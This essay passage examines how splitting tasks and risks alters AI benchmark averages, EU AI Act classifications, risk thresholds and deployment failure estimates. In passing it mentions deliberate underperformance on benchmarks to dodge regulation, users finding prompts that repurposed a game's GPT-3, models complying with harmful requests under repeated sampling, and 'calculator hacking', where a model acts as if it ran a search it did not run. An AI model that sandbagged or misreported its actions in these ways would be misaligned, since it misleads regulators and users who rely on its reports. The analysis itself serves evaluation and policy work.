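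Suppose the tasks lie on a line, r is 1, and law is far from mathematics. Each task has an interval of length 2 to itself, so each gets half the weight. If we replace mathematics with algebra and geometry, 0.2 apart, their intervals overlap by 1.8. Splitting the overlap equally gives each 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, while law still gets 2. Algebra and geometry together have 2.2 of the 4.2 units, or 52%. That is less than the 56% that A needs, so B stays ahead, 67.1 to 65.7.

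The designer has still chosen a radius and a measure of similarity. With a radius of 0.3 instead of 1, algebra and geometry overlap less and together get 57% of the weight, so A wins by 67.1 to 66.4. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the similarity measure to the designer, who could instead have compared descriptions of the tasks or checked whether the same models do well on both.

Their method also can't preserve the weights at every level of division. If somebody splits geometry into plane and solid geometry, algebra should arguably keep its quarter of the total weight, leaving an eighth for each kind of geometry. But if all three tasks are nearly identical, equal treatment would give each a sixth. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that no weighting system can always meet both requirements, and they choose equal treatment. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the approach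 to measures of similarity that don't fit ordinary geometry, but somebody still has to decide how close two items must be before they share weight.

Developers often publish only some scores, which causes a further problem. Suppose law has half the weight, algebra and geometry have a quarter each, and A's developer reports only algebra and law. Mathematics then makes up a third of A's reported weight, and A's average drops from 65 to 60. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin, 2026) found that weights based on similarity can do more harm than good in such cases, and recommends recalculating them for each model from the benchmarks reported for it. Algebra would then get geometry's share of the weight, and A's average would return to 65.

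### Inferring a common ability

Another remedy is to treat every benchmark as an imperfect measure of one underlying ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The predicted score of a model m on a benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

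where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model scores 50% when C = D. A computer estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided enough other models link the tests.

A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near its level of difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on a capability scale that arbitrarily fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Nobody sets these slopes by hand, an advantage over weights that a designer picks.

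Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't remove the problem of splitting. Dividing one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight. Suppose mathematics and law each have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and we choose the C that minimizes the squared errors in a model's scores. Model A gets 146.2 and model B gets 147.3. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry, A gets 148.5 and B gets 146.2.

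Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions, which stay the same however someone groups the questions into benchmarks. But MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so it would have 160 times as many results as a 100-question benchmark. The people who wrote the questions would then set each benchmark's weight by how many they wrote, probably without meaning to.

Using a single index also assumes that one number is enough to summarise a model's capability. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, although some correlation is inevitable because the index is built from them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor and a much smaller second one. Models score high on the second factor if they are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models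 often are. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for individual fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160. These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. The general index contains so few cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI added 34 more for the cyber version. Those 34 aren't part of the general index, so cybersecurity still has almost no influence on the measure of "general" capability.

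### Weighting by time or money

An evaluator could instead weight each task by how much time people spend on it or how much they pay for it. Both are additive, so splitting a category doesn't change its total weight. If a firm spends 30 hours a week on mathematics and 20 on law, mathematics has 60% of the weight whether the accounts list it as one item or as 18 hours of algebra and 12 of geometry. With these weights, A wins by 68 to 66.

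But if mathematicians cost the firm €40 an hour and lawyers €80, it spends €1,200 on mathematics and €1,600 on law. Mathematics then has 43% of the weight, and B wins by 68.6 to 62.9. The firm should weight by hours if it is short of staff and by money if it wants to cut its wage bill. Weighting by money is harder to justify in a national statistic, because wages understate the value of unpaid work and of work for people who can't pay much. Both hours and money also describe work as it was before AI changed it.

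Evaluators sometimes use economic value to choose tasks but not to weight them. For *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, favouring those with the highest total wages. The published version has five tasks for each occupation, so a plain average of those tasks gives all 44 occupations equal weight, whatever their size.

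### How many tasks make a model general

Regulators have to count tasks too. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) breaks the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model into four parts: a large amount of training data, self-supervision at scale (learning from raw data without human labels), significant generality, and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that makes one model for many kinds of work has to know whether they count as distinct tasks to know which obligations it has.

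Before the EU AI Act was final, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) proposed four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose. It cites a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their products were general-purpose under the draft definition at the time, and another 13% weren't sure.

Their first approach is to count the tasks a system can perform. They discuss a suggestion by Nicolas Moës that ten or more tasks from an official list might be enough. The EU had no such list, so they considered existing ones. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and groups work into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Ten tasks are 0.05% of the O*NET statements but 3% of its work activities, so the same threshold would be far easier to pass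 with the longer list. That list has separate statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, for instance, although most people would call them one task.

The second approach is to ask how well the system performs. A simple autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, but the report would be bad. Uuk and colleagues would use benchmarks to exclude such cases, which requires a pass mark for every task. Developers could avoid regulation by making their systems do badly on the benchmarks deliberately.

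The third is adaptability, meaning how easily a system learns new tasks from a few examples or none. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, was supposed to do only role-play, but users found prompts that gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities. A face recognition program is harder to repurpose. This approach covers more than what the developer advertises, but somebody must still decide whether a user has found a new task or a variation on an old one.

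The fourth is emergence, the appearance of abilities that smaller versions of a system lacked. Uuk and colleagues concede that emergence is hard to predict and that its absence proves little. Its presence may also depend on how strictly evaluators score the answers, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed. Uuk and colleagues suggest that passing a threshold on any one of the four should be enough to make a system general-purpose, although they also say that the four work best together.

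All these approaches face the objection that a single-purpose system can look general if we count its internal jobs. A transcription program may detect the language, remove background noise, tell speakers apart and add punctuation, yet its customers want only a transcript. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to a large organisation that sells one service but needs accounting, sales and personnel management to provide it. They prefer to count only what outsiders can ask for, which answers the objection. This also stops a company from making its product look more specialised by presenting a wide range of services as one simple internal mechanism, such as predicting the next word. But a regulator could still count transcription in 50 languages as either one task or 50.

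Money is no better as a test of generality. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence by how much money a system makes. They point out that this definition could make the investment company BlackRock's trading software more "general" than any language model.

The balls that Berriaud and Wattenhofer use for weights suggest a better way to count tasks, which is to divide the total space the balls cover by the size of one ball. In the example with a radius of 1, law, algebra and geometry cover 4.2 units and one ball covers 2, so they count as 2.1 tasks rather than three. "Recommending" and "advising" would count as barely more than one. A regulator that used this method would have to defend its choice of radius and similarity measure in court, but it could publish both in advance, and companies couldn't pass or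 fail just by rewording a list.

### Training compute as a substitute for counting

The European Commission chose a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its indicative criterion is that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This test is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and that number doesn't depend on how anybody divides the model's tasks.

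The Commission's threshold settles the easy cases, but disputed ones still depend on what counts as a distinct task, because the Commission allows exceptions. A model above the threshold isn't general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it may be general-purpose if it performs a wide range. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech. It generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but the Commission treats it as too narrow. That judgment requires counting transcription as one task or a few, rather than as a separate task for each language and setting.

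Training compute can also rise without making a model more general. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova discuss a common way to estimate how confident a model should be, in which developers train about five versions and see whether they agree. If each version takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁵. This exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and adds further duties, although the five versions together can do no more kinds of task than one. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova worry that the threshold will lead developers to avoid a useful safety measure. A developer might reply that it has trained five models, each below the threshold, and the dispute would then be about how to count models rather than tasks.

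Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different families of models range from no fall to fiftyfold. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with 10²³ operations one year could be matched the next by a model trained with about 1.7 × 10²². The later model would fall below the threshold, so it would count as general-purpose only if somebody examined its tasks.

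### What people use chatbots for

Records of what people ask AI systems to do could show which tasks matter most to users. But the companies that study these records must first divide them into tasks, and the two best-known studies did so differently. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenAI's.

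| | Claude study | ChatGPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Message, read with up to ten earlier ones |
| Main task list | Nearly 20,000 O*NET task statements | OpenAI's own list of 24 categories |
| Classifier | Claude | OpenAI's models |
| Share for computing | 37% (computing and mathematical occupations) | 4.2% (computer programming) |

Counting messages instead of conversations can greatly change a task's share. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations are about programming and have 15 messages each, while the other 70 have three messages each. Programming accounts for 30% of the conversations but 68% of the messages. But the choice of unit can't explain why OpenAI's figure is so much lower. Counting messages would lower Claude's 37% to 4.2% only if conversations about computing were about a thirteenth as long as the others. They are probably longer, because people come back with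 error messages and corrections.

Differences between the task lists explain another part of the gap. Anthropic's category covers whole occupations, so it includes work such as statistics and fixing networks, while OpenAI's covers only programming. O*NET also lists only paid work, so a classifier may match somebody planning a family dinner to a task that chefs do. OpenAI separated work from other uses and found that by mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Even if every programming message was for work, they would have made up only about 16% of work messages, less than half of Anthropic's figure.

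The rest of the gap is probably due mostly to the users, since Claude is especially popular with programmers. Anthropic's own figures also vary by type of customer. In September 2025, the company reported that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use on its chatbot, but 44% of use by customers who connect their own software to its models.

Classifier errors distort the measured shares of rare tasks the most. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of programming messages but wrongly applies the label to 3% of all others. If the true share is 4%, the measured share is 6.5%, an overestimate of more than half. If the true share is 37%, the measured share is 35%. Having software read the messages helps protect users' privacy but makes such errors harder to find. OpenAI checked its classifiers against people's judgments on a public collection of chats, whose users may not resemble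 OpenAI's own users.

To find out how much of the difference comes from the users, the companies could apply the same unit, task list and classifier to both sets of records. They would still need another unit for agents. The employer who asked an agent to fill a vacancy sent one message in one conversation, so either study would have counted the agent's whole night of work once.

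## Dividing risk into scenarios and setting thresholds

Companies that assess an AI system's risks list scenarios in which something goes wrong, rather than tasks. One scenario might be "an applicant tricks the hiring agent into forwarding everyone's files". They rate each scenario's likelihood and severity, and compare the result with a limit. Some older industries have numerical limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable".

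A limit like this is a threshold, so whether a risk is allowed can depend on how someone divides it. Suppose the hiring agent's supplier estimates a 5 in 10,000 chance each year that the agent will leak the whole database of applicants, and the supplier's policy forbids any risk above 1 in 10,000. The leak could happen through any of ten tools, all equally likely, but through only one of them in any year.

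| How the supplier lists the risk | Chance of each scenario | Scenarios over the limit | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 5 in 10,000 | 1 of 1 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Two scenarios | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2 of 2 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Five scenarios | 1 in 10,000 | 0 of 5 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Ten scenarios | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0 of 10 | 5 in 10,000 |

If the policy applies to each scenario separately, the supplier can comply by dividing the same risk into more scenarios, which doesn't make the applicants any safer. Including severity doesn't fix this. If a leak would cost €20 million, the expected loss is €10,000 a year in total but only €1,000 per scenario, so with a limit of €2,000 the total is still too high and each scenario still passes.

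The ten chances add up exactly because no two of the leaks can happen in the same year. If the leaks were independent, the overall chance would still be almost 5 in 10,000. But if a single flaw would open all ten tools, the overall chance could be as low as 0.5 in 10,000. An assessor who sees only the ten separate figures therefore can't tell whether the supplier is over the limit.

### Risk matrices

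Many companies sort scenarios with a risk matrix, a table with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as "low" or "medium". Splitting a scenario into narrower ones can put each in a lower likelihood band and so improve its rating.

Matrices can also misrank risks that nobody has split. For example, a matrix might have two bands on each axis and count a likelihood above 50% or a loss above €50,000 as high. A hazard with a 45% chance of costing €45,000 is low on both axes, so it is rated "low". A hazard with a 90% chance of costing €10,000 is high on one axis, so it is rated "medium". Yet the expected loss is €20,250 for the first hazard and €9,000 for the second.

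In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that this can happen systematically. He scored likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, counted anything above 0.5 as high, and considered hazards whose two scores add up to 0.75. Every hazard that the matrix rates "medium" then has a smaller expected loss than every hazard it rates "low", so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix. Severity often falls as likelihood rises in this way, as with rare disasters and frequent nuisances. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

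Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices can mislead but defends them as a way to keep a workshop on track and get timely results. That is a fair reason to use a matrix to organise a discussion, but it doesn't justify releasing a system just because every cell is green.

### Whether anyone may ignore a small risk

The supplier might say that a chance of 0.5 in 10,000 is too small to bother with. Risk analysts call such risks *de minimis*, and the de minimis principle lets people ignore them, or at least treat them differently from other risks.

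Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that the principle has no place in rational decision-making. They point out that no single probability of harm is negligible in every population. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death might seem negligible in a group of 100 people, but in a population of a billion it would kill about 100,000. The threshold therefore has to depend on how many people a decision affects, and someone must choose whether to apply it locally or globally.

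Suppose a new chemical gives each of 10 million people a 1 in a million risk of death, and they live in 1,000 towns of 10,000. Each town has about a 1% chance of a death, so each council might ignore the risk. In the country as a whole, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody dies is roughly 1 in 22,000. Local use of the principle therefore treats a nearly certain death as negligible. Global use avoids this, but the regulator must then consider everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that later decisions will add. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that people with limited information can't do this. Global use also saves no effort, which was much of the principle's appeal.

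They also argue against versions of the principle that ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical, except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the paints count as equally good under the principle. But the safer paint is at least as good in every possible situation and better in one, so a sensible committee would choose it.

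Lundgren and Stefánsson emphasise that ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it. The supplier could likewise argue that its agent's benefits justify a 5 in 10,000 chance of a leak, but its argument would have to use that figure.

Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif defended the principle in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (2022). They objected that the debate has relied too heavily on probabilities and should also consider uncertainty, meaning how much anyone knows about a risk. A company might then ignore a risk only if strong evidence supports its low probability. This would be a useful safeguard against guesswork, but the supplier could have excellent evidence about each of the ten tools and still be five times over the limit in total. Stefánsson and Lundgren replied in *Can a knowledge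 threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) by clarifying their dilemma between local and global use. Their original paper had already argued that the dilemma returns at every level of uncertainty for which somebody sets a threshold.

Martin Smith tried to solve the splitting problem. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) describes his example of a house that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, equally likely to be either of two types. If the owner may ignore risks below 1 in 15,000, he may ignore the asbestos when he lists the types separately, because each has a 1 in 20,000 chance, but not when he lists them together. Smith proposes that we instead ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need a special explanation. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does.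 Finding one type or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type, so nobody can divide a risk that matters into parts that are all abnormal enough to ignore.

Smith's proposal stops that trick, but Lundgren and Stefánsson object that it lets people ignore too much. Some diseases are abnormal but cheap to treat, and some abnormal harms are probable. Others are worse because they are abnormal, such as extreme levels of the radioactive gas radon in a building. Under the proposal, the supplier could also ignore all ten leaks if each would need a special explanation, such as a programming error.

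Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls any rule that ignores improbable possibilities "inescapably partition-sensitive", which means that its advice changes with how somebody describes the world. Petra Kosonen's "tail discounting" may be an exception. According to the *Summary* of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, it ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes. Suppose the ten leaks are the worst things that could happen, and the supplier may ignore the worst outcomes up to a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. It must still count the remaining 4 in 10,000, however long its list is. Unfortunately, the worst outcomes are often the ones a safety policy exists to prevent. (Kosonen argues that human extinction would usually still count, because both better and worse outcomes are likely enough.)

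Lundgren and Stefánsson are right that a risk's small size doesn't justify leaving it out of the total. A company with limited time may still have to set some scenarios aside, but it can check that their combined risk is small.

### How a list changes people's estimates

So far the supplier has been dividing fixed figures. In practice people have to estimate them, and their estimates depend on the list of scenarios they are given.

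Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and gave about 8 to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition or vandalism. If they had moved those causes into "all other problems", that branch would have received about 47, but they gave it only 14. A third group, whose diagram left out a different set of three branches, should have given it about 61 but gave it only 23. Experienced mechanics made similar mistakes. People also judged a branch more important when the diagram split it in two.

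Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo (1988) found the same neglect of missing branches among managers in the hospitality industry. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) suggested that part of the effect comes from ambiguous categories. Someone who sees no "ignition" branch may put an ignition fault under a remaining branch rather than forget it.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) studied the opposite change, "unpacking" a category by naming its parts. They asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Students who estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes gave an average of 58%. Students who considered the parts separately gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler explained that naming a possibility brings it to mind and makes it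 seem better supported. The higher figure was also more accurate, since about nine in ten deaths were from natural causes.

Experts do this too. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a patient to physicians and asked each of them to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. However, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking could lower an estimate when the examples named were unusual, such as rare diseases.

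If ten specialists each assess one of the supplier's tools, their estimates may well add up to more than a single person's estimate for the whole leak. Raising the total by the same proportion as in the natural-causes question (73 ÷ 58, or 1.26) would give about 6.3 in 10,000. But each of the ten scenarios would have a chance of only 0.63 in 10,000, still below the limit. Splitting the leak into more scenarios could therefore make it look more likely overall and still help the supplier comply.

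Scenarios missing from the list are a bigger problem for a new technology. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the main weakness of current AI risk analysis is that analysts can't list the catastrophes whose probabilities they should estimate. It recommends that one group write detailed scenarios and another independently estimate their likelihood and damage. This should produce a fuller list, but the experiments with the car suggest that analysts will give too little weight to whatever is still missing, even if the list ends with "anything else".

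### From one response to a whole deployment

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a model that produces a billion responses will fail about 1,000 times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate failures in deployment. It also finds that the ratios between models' failure rates depend on whether "failure" covers only harmful output or also includes failing to refuse and producing gibberish.

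The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one. A model that gives a million responses a day at this rate should fail once a day on average, but the chance that it fails at least once on a given day is about 63%, because it would fail two or three times on some days and not at all on others.

A limit on the chance of failure therefore means little unless we know what it applies to. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, each of whom receives 1,000 responses a year. The developer replaces the model every three months, and a rule limits the chance of failure to at most 1 in 10,000.

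| The limit applies to each | Responses covered | Highest failure rate allowed per response |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| User, per year | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Model | 250 million | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| Year, for all models | 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

The strictest of these limits is a billion times as strict as the loosest. If the developer releases four models in a year, a limit per model also lets it take about four times as much risk that year as a limit per year would.

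The right unit depends on the harm. If a failure means bad medical advice, a limit per user makes sense, because it stops the heaviest users from bearing a large risk. If one failure could cause a catastrophe, the limit should cover the whole deployment. The time period matters too. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, American agencies often treat a 1 in a million risk over a 70-year lifetime as negligible. The British nuclear industry considers a 1 in a million risk every year broadly acceptable, which adds up to about 70 times as much risk over the same lifetime.

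Tests that check only one response per request can miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five older open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable response to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 varied responses to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so two models that look equally safe when each request is sent once can differ when requests are repeated.

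Developers can't test a model on billions of requests before release, so they try to forecast its rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce some harmful behaviour, then predicts how risky the riskiest queries in a much larger set would be. It distinguishes three measures of risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing instructions for making chlorine gas, the *worst-query risk* (the highest chance for any one query) is 0.01%. The *behaviour frequency* (the share of queries whose chance exceeds a set level, such as 50%) is zero. But the *aggregate risk* (the chance of getting the instructions at least once after asking every query once) is over 99.99%. In the paper's experiments, aggregate risk was sometimes high even when no single query was risky.

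The method transforms the scores of the highest-scoring test queries so that they usually fall close to a straight line, then extends the line to forecast risk across more queries. Forecasts of the worst-query risk among up to 90,000 queries, based on at most 1,000 test queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

The line can mislead if the test lacks some rare type of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They propose training models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced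 the squared error by factors of about 60 and 14 in their two main experiments.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, though, the predictions were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment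 and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. The method can also miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For these, they suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the resulting bias.

### Units in developers' safety policies

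According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, most developers of the most advanced models mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions, rather than limits on the probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that many of these thresholds, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon, are too vague to enforce consistently. If a model gives slight help with each of ten steps, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the help is meaningful.

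*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" any threat scenario on a list. Dividing the scenarios can make this policy stricter. If one scenario covers an entire attack, from design to release, a model that solves only the design problem may not enable it. If each stage is a separate scenario, the same model does enable the design scenario. The developer thus has a reason to write broad scenarios, whereas the hiring agent's supplier had a reason to write narrow ones. A harmful project can also consist of requests that each look harmless, so assessing each request separately may miss it.

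Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but their baselines differ. If the baseline is the previous model, a developer can divide a risk across releases. Five releases that each add 0.8 in 10,000 would all pass a limit of 1 in 10,000, though together they add 4 in 10,000. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before the first release, would prevent this.

Anthropic divides chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. The threshold for novel weapons is higher, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). One reason for the division is that existing vaccines and detectors may not work against a new weapon. But a modified version of a known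 pathogen could fit either category, and the precautions would depend on which one Anthropic chose.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. If the policy had counted only observed speed-up from current models, the company would not have met the threshold on those grounds.

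The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They set measurable tiers for each risk, mostly based on the model's capabilities, and must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Having to judge the overall risk should stop a developer from passing only because it has divided the risk into many small parts. But developers must work out for themselves how to combine different risks, such as cyber attacks and manipulation. The Code also applies to one model at a time, so nobody has to add up the risks from all of a company's models.

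### Assessing the total first

The supplier could avoid the splitting problem by estimating the total first and dividing it afterwards. It would compare 5 in 10,000 with the limit, see that it had failed, and use the list of tools only to locate the needed repairs. This is the right approach for an additive quantity, but it has two difficulties.

Somebody has to decide which risks the total includes. The National Academies describe the same problem with pollution, where a regulator could limit the risk from each chemical or from a combination, such as everything one factory emits, or everything in the air, in drinking water or in food. As Lundgren and Stefánsson would add, nobody can assess the total for everyone, forever, but an incomplete total can still be useful. It should cover at least everything the decision would change. For the supplier, that means all ten tools and every employer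 that will use the agent. A regulator who licenses many suppliers needs a wider total, because a hundred suppliers could each be just below the limit and together create too much risk.

Nobody can observe the frequency of something that has never happened, so an estimate of the total usually has to start from scenarios. The students who judged "natural causes" as a whole were also further from the truth than those who judged its parts. The supplier should therefore list the scenarios, estimate each one, allow for overlap, and add something for scenarios the list has missed. Most importantly, the limit should apply to the sum.

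After that, the supplier can divide the *limit* of 1 in 10,000 among the scenarios. It might reserve 0.3 in 10,000 for leaks nobody has thought of and give each of the ten tools 0.07 in 10,000. Each tool currently has a 0.5 in 10,000 chance of a leak, so its engineers would have to make it about seven times safer. If somebody then split "leaks by email" into "leaks in the text" and "leaks in attachments", the two would have to share the 0.07.

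## Purpose and use as units of regulation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act sets few numerical limits on risk, and for most AI systems the risk category depends on the system's purpose. A provider whose system ranks job applicants has more duties than one whose system recommends films, regardless of how often either system fails. Whoever describes a system's purpose therefore helps decide which duties apply.

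### How the AI Act attaches duties to a purpose

A provider's documents define its system's intended purpose. The system is normally high-risk if that purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. (A separate rule covers AI in products that already need independent safety checks.) A use in one of these areas that isn't listed doesn't make a system high-risk. The employment entry covers recruiting and selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

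Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it is intended only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
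- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must record their reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

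Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

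The most detailed guide to the classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but the guidelines were still a draft in early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

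### The hiring agent at three grains

The hiring agent's night of work fits at least three descriptions: writing emails, sorting applications and filling a vacancy. The draft guidelines contain examples close to each.

| Description of the purpose | Exemption available | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails that acknowledge applications or report results | Narrow procedural task | Probably not |
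| Sorting applications by type of degree | Procedural or preparatory task | Probably not |
| Sorting applications by merit | None | Yes |
| Filling a vacancy, including the ranking | None | Yes |

The European Commission exempts software that sends personalised emails acknowledging job applications, because these emails don't affect anyone's chance of being hired. The same reasoning should cover emails that only report a decision already made.

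Software for "sorting applications" could be high-risk or exempt. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use, yet the draft guidelines exempt software that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The distinction depends on whether the software makes a value judgment. Putting degrees into standard categories qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably does not. The Commission treats job descriptions similarly. A program that writes one from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, while a program that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk.

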